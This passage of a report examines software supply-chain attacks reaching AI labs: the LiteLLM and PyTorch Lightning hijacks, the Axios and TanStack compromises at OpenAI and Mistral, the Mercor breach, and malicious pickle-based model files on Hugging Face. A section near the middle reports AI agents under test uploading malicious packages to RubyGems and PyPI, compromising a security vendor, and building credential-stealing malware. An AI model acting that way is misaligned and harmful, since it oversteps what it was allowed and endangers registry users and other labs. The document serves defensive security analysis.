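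LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that let the scanner do damage there. The pipeline did not fix Trivy to a known version, so it could pick up the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which a scanner does not need but the malicious Trivy could read.

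On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, which discovered the malware, found no matching release for either version in LiteLLM's public code repository, so a user who compared the repository with PyPI could have noticed the discrepancy.

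In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component, so developers who used only the library were not affected. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Pip is itself a Python program, and FutureSearch concluded that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. Both versions stole SSH keys, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets, and credentials for cloud services and for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also lists database passwords.

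A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again and launched another, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch traced one such crash to LiteLLM and published the finding. The attackers then tried to slow the response. At 12:44 UTC they flooded the GitHub discussion of the problem with messages from automated accounts, and they used stolen maintainer accounts to close it, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026).

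Many people could have installed LiteLLM without knowing it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list it as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package. A development team can protect itself with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package its program uses. But the lock file doesn't protect people who install a library the team publishes, because their installers follow the looser version limits in the library's own list of dependencies.

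LiteLLM's official container image fixes the versions of its dependencies and was safe in March, as was the company's cloud service.

### Was the March window 40 minutes or three hours?

LiteLLM announced that the packages were available for "about 40 minutes" before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked new installs. FutureSearch gave 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. In August, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) still gave 40 minutes.

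The longer figure comes from an alert by NHS Digital (2026), which handles technology for the health service in England. It puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, 2 hours and 59 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because its own staff imposed the quarantine. PyPI's timeline is also hard to reconcile with a quarantine at 11:25. It received the first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, just before noon if the upload was at 10:39. Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48. If the 46-minute figure were right, PyPI would have blocked LiteLLM before anyone had reported it. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice than in its headline figure, and counted anyone who installed the package before 16:00 as possibly affected.

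The remaining difference between PyPI's and NHS Digital's figures is less than half an hour, and may depend partly on which of the two uploads PyPI counted from. The best estimate of the window is about two and a half hours. The difference between that and 40 minutes matters for shared risk because a system that installs the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a malicious version in two and a half hours, compared with about one in thirty-five in 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs were fetching the latest version.

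As in the torchtriton case, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media named Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division, Samsung and Salesforce as potentially affected. CloudSEK says its figures are reconstructed estimates of who could have received the malicious code and need independent verification. SOCRadar's similar total of about 434,000 is not a count of confirmed victims either. It counts pipeline files, and one organisation may have many of them.

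### PyTorch Lightning in April 2026

The PyTorch Lightning library handles the routine parts of a PyTorch training program, such as looping over the data and saving progress. It normally runs in the same process as PyTorch, so it is much closer to a model's weights than LiteLLM is.

On 30 April attackers took over the account that publishes the package and released version 2.6.2, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026). Version 2.6.3 followed 13 minutes later. By then 2.6.2 had already attracted suspicion, so users might have mistaken the new version for a fix. Sonatype, which sells software supply-chain security, found the same malicious code in both versions, with small changes that it thinks the attackers made to avoid detection.

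The code ran when a program imported Lightning. It started a silent background process that collected credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, GitHub access tokens, environment variables and local credential files. It could also download more code from a server the attackers controlled.

The malware also tried to spread by publishing infected versions of other software projects when it found tokens that gave access to them. One researcher who imported Lightning could therefore have infected every package they had permission to publish. Sonatype considers the attack part of a series of self-spreading attacks, which continued on 11 May with the TanStack attack.

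Lightning's developers advised users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every credential on affected machines and rebuild those machines from a clean state. Their advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPI Package Versions* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gave no exposure window or download count. They were still investigating the root cause when they updated the advisory on 12 May. Sonatype found that someone had taken over the publisher's account, but not how they did it.

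Neither Sonatype nor the developers describe the malware copying model weights or interfering with training.

### LiteLLM again in October 2026

The second LiteLLM hijack started with a mistake in May. Two of the company's staff reconstructed the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But they never revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied the file.

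An attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later. The Agent Platform needed access to GitHub to propose its changes, and LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of the company's GitHub organisation owner. The token had no limits on what it could do. It also didn't trigger the extra identity check that GitHub usually requires before sensitive changes, because GitHub treats such a token as having already passed it. The token gave the attacker an owner's control over all of LiteLLM's repositories.

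That night the attacker ran short-lived jobs in the build system to collect more credentials, including two engineers' GitHub tokens, and deleted the job records within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The attacker also reached several other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to AI providers' models.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository with a nearly identical name. The attacker first proposed the change in the ordinary way but could not get it approved, because few people had the right to approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch that protection off.

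Releases usually also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities because this left less conspicuous traces in the logs.

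Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and container images followed six minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them. Outsiders noticed the October release after 26 minutes, compared with 79 for the March ones, but in both months the quarantine came more than an hour after the first report.

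The new malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, as Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* explains. It stole most of what the March versions stole, plus passwords saved in web browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the model-provider keys in the LiteLLM server's database. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports a second component that gave the attacker a way back into the machine. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) also describes code that could load further programs remotely. Deleting the package and changing passwords would therefore not have been enough to clean an infected machine.

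The March attack on LiteLLM did not affect people who used its container images, but in October the images were malicious too. The attacker also replaced the images behind general labels such as "latest", so any server that fetched "latest" during the attack received the malicious version. Customers using the private enterprise release were not affected.

After March, LiteLLM began to separate the steps of its pipeline, use fixed versions of its tools and sign its container images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system in which PyPI accepts uploads only from a build workflow that the project has named in advance, using credentials that expire quickly. FutureSearch had argued in March that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the first attack, because the attacker would have needed to compromise the workflow itself and not just steal a password. In October the attacker did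 compromise the workflow, and LiteLLM's genuine pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version with a valid signature.

LiteLLM responded by removing every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers. According to updates to its notice, it replaced its signing key on 23 October and, from mid-November, signed releases without a stored key, so that there is no permanent signing key to steal.

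### The three hijacks compared

| | LiteLLM, 24 March | PyTorch Lightning, 30 April | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | A malicious Trivy scanner read publishing credentials in the build pipeline | Attackers took over the publisher's account by an unknown method | An unrevoked key led to an owner's GitHub token and then to the build pipeline |
| What set the code off | Loading the server component (1.82.7) or any start of Python (1.82.8) | Importing the package | Any start of Python |
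| What it took | SSH keys, cloud and Kubernetes credentials, database passwords, environment variables | Cloud and GitHub credentials, environment variables, credential files | Similar credentials, plus browser passwords, AI tool tokens and stored model-provider keys |
| Exposure window | About 2.5 hours | Not stated by the developers | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 34 minutes for container images |
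| Known reach | More than 119,000 downloads; victims not counted | No count from the developers | Unknown as of 31 October |
| Sources | PyPI; Dholakia and Jaff; LiteLLM; FutureSearch | Sonatype; OSV | Jensen and Wang; Cornelißen; The Hacker News; Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* |

All three attacks targeted credentials, which are quick to copy and useful until someone revokes them. The danger therefore lasts longer than the exposure windows. A key stolen in March would still work in December if its owner never learned of the theft, just as LiteLLM's own master key still worked in October.

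The two LiteLLM attacks also reached the same registry by different routes, with the March attackers bypassing the build pipeline and the October attacker going through it. A defence against only one route leaves the other open, and an organisation that installs LiteLLM has no direct control over either.

### Who was behind the attacks?

Investigators attribute the March attack on LiteLLM to a criminal group called TeamPCP, which Google tracks as UNC6780. Integrity360 describes the group as financially motivated and mentions a reported tie to LAPSUS$, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces one campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March, then moved to a self-spreading program on npm and a code scanner from the security company Checkmarx before reaching LiteLLM. Three days after the LiteLLM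 attack, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for the communications company Telnyx, also appeared on PyPI and stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

There is fairly strong evidence that the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks were part of a single campaign. According to Snyk, the malicious Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code as the malicious LiteLLM versions. FutureSearch also cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy, who found a 76% overlap between the automated accounts that flooded the LiteLLM discussion and those that had earlier tried to suppress warnings about Trivy.

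LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker, and The Hacker News calls the attacker unknown. The search for keys to AI providers' models suggests that the attacker wanted to use or resell access to them, but many kinds of attacker would find such keys valuable. Different groups may have carried out the two attacks on the company, since the October attacker got in through a key that anyone could have found in a public repository. The Lightning developers did not name an attacker in their advisory either.

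*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group in August. Amazon also says generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. Its attribution concerns the wider run of attacks and does not establish who hijacked Lightning or who returned to LiteLLM in October.

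It matters to frontier labs whether criminals or states are behind a hijack, because the two may use the same stolen credentials differently. A criminal group can make money quickly from cloud accounts, cryptocurrency or extortion, while a government might be more willing to wait and work its way towards a lab's models. The malware in the three hijacks would have served either purpose.

### Malicious packages from AI systems under test

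In two separate incidents in 2026, AI systems under test also placed malicious packages on public registries. OpenAI's agents did so on RubyGems, the package registry for Ruby, and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so on PyPI. Reports of the two incidents appeared on consecutive days in September.

On 11 May AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems. A group of AI researchers disclosed this on 11 September and said they believed internal OpenAI agents were responsible, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident to *The Wall Street Journal*. Its spokesperson said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out "benign tasks" and retrieve public information. OpenAI said it would continue to investigate as part of a broader review of its agents' behaviour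 during training and testing.

OpenAI's account of the agents' purpose and the researchers' description of the packages can both be true, because an agent may upload a harmful package while pursuing a harmless goal. The registry has to deal with the package either way. The uploads happened on the same day as the TanStack attack, which reached OpenAI, but The News International does not connect the two. It notes that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face about two months later.

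Outside researchers publicly disclosed the uploads four months after they occurred. In the PyPI case, by contrast, the public explanation came from the model's developer, Anthropic. It found that biased reasoning and recklessness led Claude Mythos 5 to publish malware on PyPI and compromise a security vendor (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack*).

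Both cases show that frontier labs can be a source of malicious packages as well as a target. Competing labs also use PyPI, so one lab's test can put others at risk. Compromising a security vendor is especially dangerous because its products often run inside its customers' build pipelines, as Trivy did inside LiteLLM's.

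## Which frontier labs have been hit through shared code?

Two frontier labs, OpenAI and Mistral, have published notices that malicious versions of shared packages ran on their machines. OpenAI published one after the Axios compromise in March 2026 and another after the TanStack attack in May. The TanStack attack also hit Mistral, making it the clearest public case of one attack harming two labs. Several labs also faced an indirect risk when attackers used LiteLLM to break into Mercor, which supplies them with training data. None of the notices mentions stolen model weights or interference with training.

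### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. In late March 2026, attackers took over an account and used it to compromise Axios, according to Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*. On 31 March, an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

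The workflow signed OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A company signs an application with a certificate, a digital credential that lets a computer check who made the application. Apple also requires a second check, called notarization, in which it scans an application before macOS will open it without a warning. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and the notarization material, so someone who stole them might have been able to pass off malware as an OpenAI product.

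OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate. It based this on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, and other factors it did not specify. It also reviewed every application notarized with the old material and found no unexpected ones. That review would not have detected a stolen certificate that had not yet been used.

OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It delayed revoking the old one because revocation might have caused macOS to block new downloads of the genuine applications. It stopped new notarizations with the old certificate and gave users until 8 May to update. Until then, macOS would by default have blocked a fake application signed with the old certificate, although a user could have overridden the block.

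OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the workflow's settings. The workflow identified a tool by a label that can later be moved to different code, as attackers did with Trivy's labels before the first LiteLLM hijack. It also set no minimum age for new packages. The company found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software.

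### One attack, two labs

The attackers published the malicious TanStack packages, which carried a self-spreading worm, on 11 May through the project's own release pipeline, which they had taken over mid-build, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. The wider campaign, which researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI. The security firm OX Security put the affected packages' total downloads at over 518 million, but that figure appears to include their harmless versions.

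At OpenAI, the malware ran on two employees' devices. It used their access to reach a limited set of internal source code repositories and stole some credentials stored there. OpenAI said the attackers got no other information or code. The repositories held the signing keys for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. OpenAI did not specify whether these were among the stolen credentials, but began replacing all the keys.

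The version numbers in OpenAI's two notices suggest that the Mac certificate it replaced in May was the one it had introduced after the Axios attack. OpenAI had planned to revoke the older certificate on 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack.

OpenAI isolated the two devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no further intrusion. According to OpenAI, the attack succeeded because the two employees' devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. The company had sped up the introduction of new controls after the Axios attack, including a minimum age for packages, but it was installing them in stages. Almost six weeks after that attack, OpenAI was still vulnerable, although it knew about the weakness and had chosen a remedy.

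Mistral's infection began with one developer's device. The worm then published malicious versions of the company's client libraries, which customers use to call Mistral's models. The first appeared on npm at 22:45 UTC, according to GitLab's advisory database, less than three and a half hours after the TanStack packages. The npm versions stayed up until 01:53 but could not do any harm, because their startup script referred to a file that did not exist. The malicious Python version, which appeared on PyPI after midnight, did work. On Linux, it started collecting credentials as soon as a program imported it.

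Mistral said the attack had no impact on its global infrastructure, and closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack.

The same worm did different damage at OpenAI and Mistral. As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI lost credentials but the infection stayed inside the company, while Mistral's infection spread to packages that its customers install. This is probably because the infected devices had different access. Mistral's developer probably had some way to publish the client libraries, while the OpenAI employees could read repositories that held keys. Neither company has confirmed this explanation.

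The attack fits the IEC's definition of a common cause failure because both labs used the same component and installed the compromised version during the same period. It was a mild case, since both companies say the attack stopped well short of their models.

The compromise at Mistral matters to other labs because the software labs share includes packages they publish themselves. vLLM depends on a Mistral package, mistral_common, which Mistral did not report as affected. If the worm had published a malicious version of that package, the attack could have reached people using vLLM to serve other companies' models.

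### The offer of Mistral's code for sale

In mid-May someone using the name TeamPCP, the group investigators blame for the first LiteLLM hijack, offered on a hacking forum to sell about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories to a single buyer for $25,000. The seller threatened to publish them all if nobody bought them within a week.

Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports a claim that the archive held about five gigabytes, including software for training, fine-tuning and running models. The seller listed plausible repository names but gave no sample files or proof of access, and Hackread found no public evidence that the files were authentic. The list is weak evidence because an intruder might see repository names without being able to copy the repositories.

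Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that attackers had compromised a codebase management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* presents the theft of 450 repositories as a fact, but Mistral's statement did not confirm it.

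This statement is hard to reconcile with the advisory, in which Mistral said that one developer's device was involved and its infrastructure was not affected. A system that manages code would normally count as infrastructure. The two may be consistent if the attackers used the developer's account to read some repositories without breaking into the system, or if Mistral used "global infrastructure" to mean only the systems that serve customers. Either way, Mistral has conceded that the attackers reached more than the advisory suggests.

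The offer was for source code, and five gigabytes is too little for the weights of a large model. If the offer was genuine, the training code could still help a competitor, or help an intruder plan a later attack on the weights. Both outlets reported on the offer before the one-week deadline.

### Mercor and the labs it supplied

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data for AI labs. In early April 2026, it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Its customers at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

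Mercor finished its investigation in June and wrote to the people who work for it. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and the intruder downloaded data. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for only about two and a half hours. Mercor wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but by its own dates the intruder may have had access for up to six days. The letter also describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, apparently confusing it with Trivy.

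The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed the theft and put the total at about four terabytes. Based on court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Most of the data was therefore personal. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that at least seven class-action lawsuits followed. The exposed material included screenshots from workers' computers, which might also show tasks they were doing for labs.

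The labs had a different worry, that rivals could learn how they train their models. Much of a model's skill comes from a late stage of training, in which experts write example answers and grade the model's attempts against written criteria. A rival who obtained those criteria would learn which abilities a lab was trying to improve and how it judged success. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, reported that the breach might have exposed how labs select data, instruct people to label it and plan their training.

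According to a personal blog (ajing, 2026), the stolen data included 84 online workspaces with training data and grading criteria that Mercor had produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind. The blogger relied on published reports and did not examine the data. Nolan described similar reports about customers' datasets as unconfirmed, and Mercor's letter covers only personal information.

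Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, without a public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April, and The Next Web reported that Google was understood to be assessing the breach.

By July Mercor had lost Meta as a customer, but *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The breach therefore did little to reduce the labs' reliance on a common supplier. The labs that stayed may have learned that their losses were small or found Mercor too useful to leave.

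Information stolen from Mercor, a supplier, helped outsiders gain unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, within weeks of the breach, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic had released the model to only a few organisations. It said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no indication that its own systems were affected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The outsiders reportedly also relied on a contractor's access, and used the model rather than copying its weights.

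A lab with no LiteLLM on its own machines could still have been exposed through Mercor. To assess this risk, a lab would need to know what software its suppliers install, which is harder to find out than what its own staff install.

### What the labs have disclosed

The four confirmed incidents became public at different speeds, and each of the companies wanted someone outside it to do something.

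| Organisation | Attack | Announcement | What people outside had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Axios, 31 March | 10 April | Update Mac applications by 8 May |
| OpenAI | TanStack, 11 May | 13 May | Update Mac applications by 12 June |
| Mistral | TanStack, 11 May | 12 May | Remove the malicious packages and replace exposed credentials |
| Mercor | LiteLLM, 24 March | Confirmed to the press by 2 April; full letter on 25 June | Watch for identity theft and sign up for credit monitoring |

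This pattern suggests the public record is incomplete. If malware stole credentials from a lab's laptop and the lab replaced them the same day, no customer would need to act, and the lab might have little reason to announce it. Two of the three lab notices might not exist if OpenAI had kept its signing keys elsewhere.

Coverage of the attacks by The Next Web, TechRadar and Hackread mentions no comparable notice from Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. That is weak evidence that they were unaffected, because TanStack's most popular affected package alone has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, and other labs may well use it. Anthropic leaked some of its own code in the same week as the Axios compromise, but Built In attributes the leak to a packaging error in a routine update, not to shared software.

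In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* named organisations that had credentials stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM, including Cisco and the London Stock Exchange Group. The only frontier lab it named was Amazon, if Amazon counts as one. The names are only examples, and a stolen credential does not prove that anyone used it to break in.

The same article reports that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the captured keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. This is a reason for caution about companies' assurances. OpenAI's statement that it replaced all the affected credentials may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it.

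### Neither package was machine-learning software

Axios and TanStack are tools for building web applications. The Axios attack reached OpenAI through a workflow for signing Mac applications, and the TanStack attack reached it through employees' devices. A lab's choice between PyTorch and JAX would not have affected either attack. LiteLLM is more closely related to AI, but it passes requests to finished models and isn't used to train them.

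These cases show that attackers can reach a frontier lab through a popular package that has nothing to do with models, so an inventory of a lab's machine-learning software would miss the components behind every confirmed case. But they are not evidence that a malicious framework release has ever reached a lab's training machines. Frameworks may be better protected, labs may install them more carefully, or attackers may prefer packages with more users, but the public record does not establish which.

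Attacks on web software can also put machine-learning software at risk. At Mistral, an attack that began with JavaScript packages produced a malicious Python package within hours, on the registry that supplies PyTorch and most of its dependencies. The seller of the alleged Mistral code also referred to earlier TeamPCP activity involving Lightning AI, the company behind PyTorch Lightning. If the seller's claim is true, the group that reached two labs through a web library had already attacked a library that runs alongside PyTorch during training.

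## How can a model file carry an attack?

The attacks described so far arrived in software packages, which people expect to contain code. A saved model is nearly all numbers, but some common file formats also hold instructions that a computer carries out when someone loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can run code on the machine of anyone who loads the model.

### Why loading a model can run code

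The best-known of these formats is pickle, Python's own method of saving objects. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows in order when it loads the file. Most instructions do simple jobs, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025).

Pickle files can call functions because Python cannot rebuild every object from its parts alone. Suppose a programmer saves a table of temperatures. The pickle might contain instructions to make a list of the readings, import the function that builds tables, and call it with the list. An attacker could edit the file to name a function that starts another program instead. That program would run with the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

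Python's documentation warns people not to load pickles from sources they don't trust, and security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Pickle spread through machine learning anyway, because it is convenient and can save almost any Python object. PyTorch's standard function for saving models uses it. Users may not notice the pickle, because frameworks often pack it into an archive with the weights.

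### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with "real, harmful payloads" (*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*). A payload is the part of malware that does the damage. About 95% of the models used PyTorch, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

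One of the models, from a new user, opened a remote shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to the attacker's server but received no commands before the connection ended a day later. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a nearly identical model told people not to download it, so JFrog suspected that researchers had made both models. Users still complained about another model from the uploader of the nearly identical one, and Hugging Face blocked it.

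JFrog also wrote that most of the seemingly malicious payloads came from researchers or from people seeking rewards for finding flaws. One only opened the calculator on a Mac. The number of genuine attacks was therefore probably much smaller than the count of 100 harmful models.

Another security firm, ReversingLabs, reported finding two models with remote shells in February 2025. The Next Web (2026) dates the first findings by both firms to 2024 and concludes that the problem has since grown.

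JFrog's newer figures support that conclusion. JFrog (2026) counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, the first year its annual report covered them. Their payloads could steal credentials, run an attacker's code or take over a machine remotely, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. Users published 1.4 million new models on the hub that year, roughly 2,800 for each malicious one. JFrog found more than 171,000 malicious packages on npm, but warned that such counts are a poor guide to harm. In one npm campaign, eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets.

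Several cases in 2026 were clearly real attacks rather than researchers' tests. In May, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and published a fake under a similar name. The security firm HiddenLayer identified it on 7 May. By then the page showed more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure HiddenLayer thought "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The attacker relied on instructions telling users to run a script, not on a pickle. The script fetched a credential stealer for Windows, and Hugging Face later disabled access to the fake (The Hacker News, 2026).

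In October, researchers found fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no neural network, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026).

On 24 November an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake version of Meta's Llama that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's machine and leaked the agent's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of the malware's methods didn't need pickle either. A settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had allowed the model to run its own code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

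Attackers have also used other formats. A November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

### Flagged files are mostly not attacks

Scanners flag far more models than anyone has shown to be malicious. Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, has identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. A flag often means only that a file could run code or uses a function an attacker might also use.

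The Next Web reports that more than four million models were scanned, which would make the flagged share a little over 1%. But *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the total as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories, so the flagged share is nearer 4% of repositories.

Hugging Face's own warnings can also be wrong. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of their pickle files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were YOLO object-detection models from Ultralytics, which need a general-purpose Python function that attacks also use.

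The researchers then inspected 685 pickle files that had no scan result and found nothing malicious in them either. They did not check the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution" in the same way. Sampling popular models also makes a clean result more likely, since a malicious upload may disappear before it attracts many users.

### Scanning, safetensors and weights-only loading

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an antivirus program and lists the functions that each pickle imports. It also uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and in October 2025 it announced that it was adding VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. According to JFrog, in 2024 Hugging Face marked dangerous pickles as unsafe but still let people download them.

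The main drawback of scanning is false alarms. The hub's pickle scanner wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless files that Qin and colleagues inspected. JFrog (2025) cited the "staggering" rate of false alarms as a reason for adding its own scanner to the hub, though JFrog sells scanning and had an interest in the comparison. Scanners also miss some malicious files. One that Kellas and colleagues tested missed 9 out of 84.

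Newer tools look at what a file does as well as which functions it names. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces a pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the steps fit ordinary model loading. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the model and watches for actions the model should not need, such as starting another program. The system raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

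A different approach is to remove the instructions from the file. Safetensors, which dates from September 2022, does this by storing only the weights. Loading such a file takes very few kinds of operation, and independent auditors have reviewed the format. But users must still get the program that uses the weights from somewhere else and trust it. In 2024, HiddenLayer demonstrated another weak point, outside the format itself, by using a malicious PyTorch model to attack the service that converts old files to safetensors.

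Many model owners add a safetensors version but keep the pickle file for people with older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025.

PyTorch responded with weights-only loading, which still reads pickles but allows only a short list of trusted functions. If a file references any other function, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced the mode in November 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The stable release of that version came out in January 2025, though Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024.

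In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even when loaded in weights-only mode. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it. The people most at risk were therefore those who had chosen this safer mode on an older version and thought it protected them.

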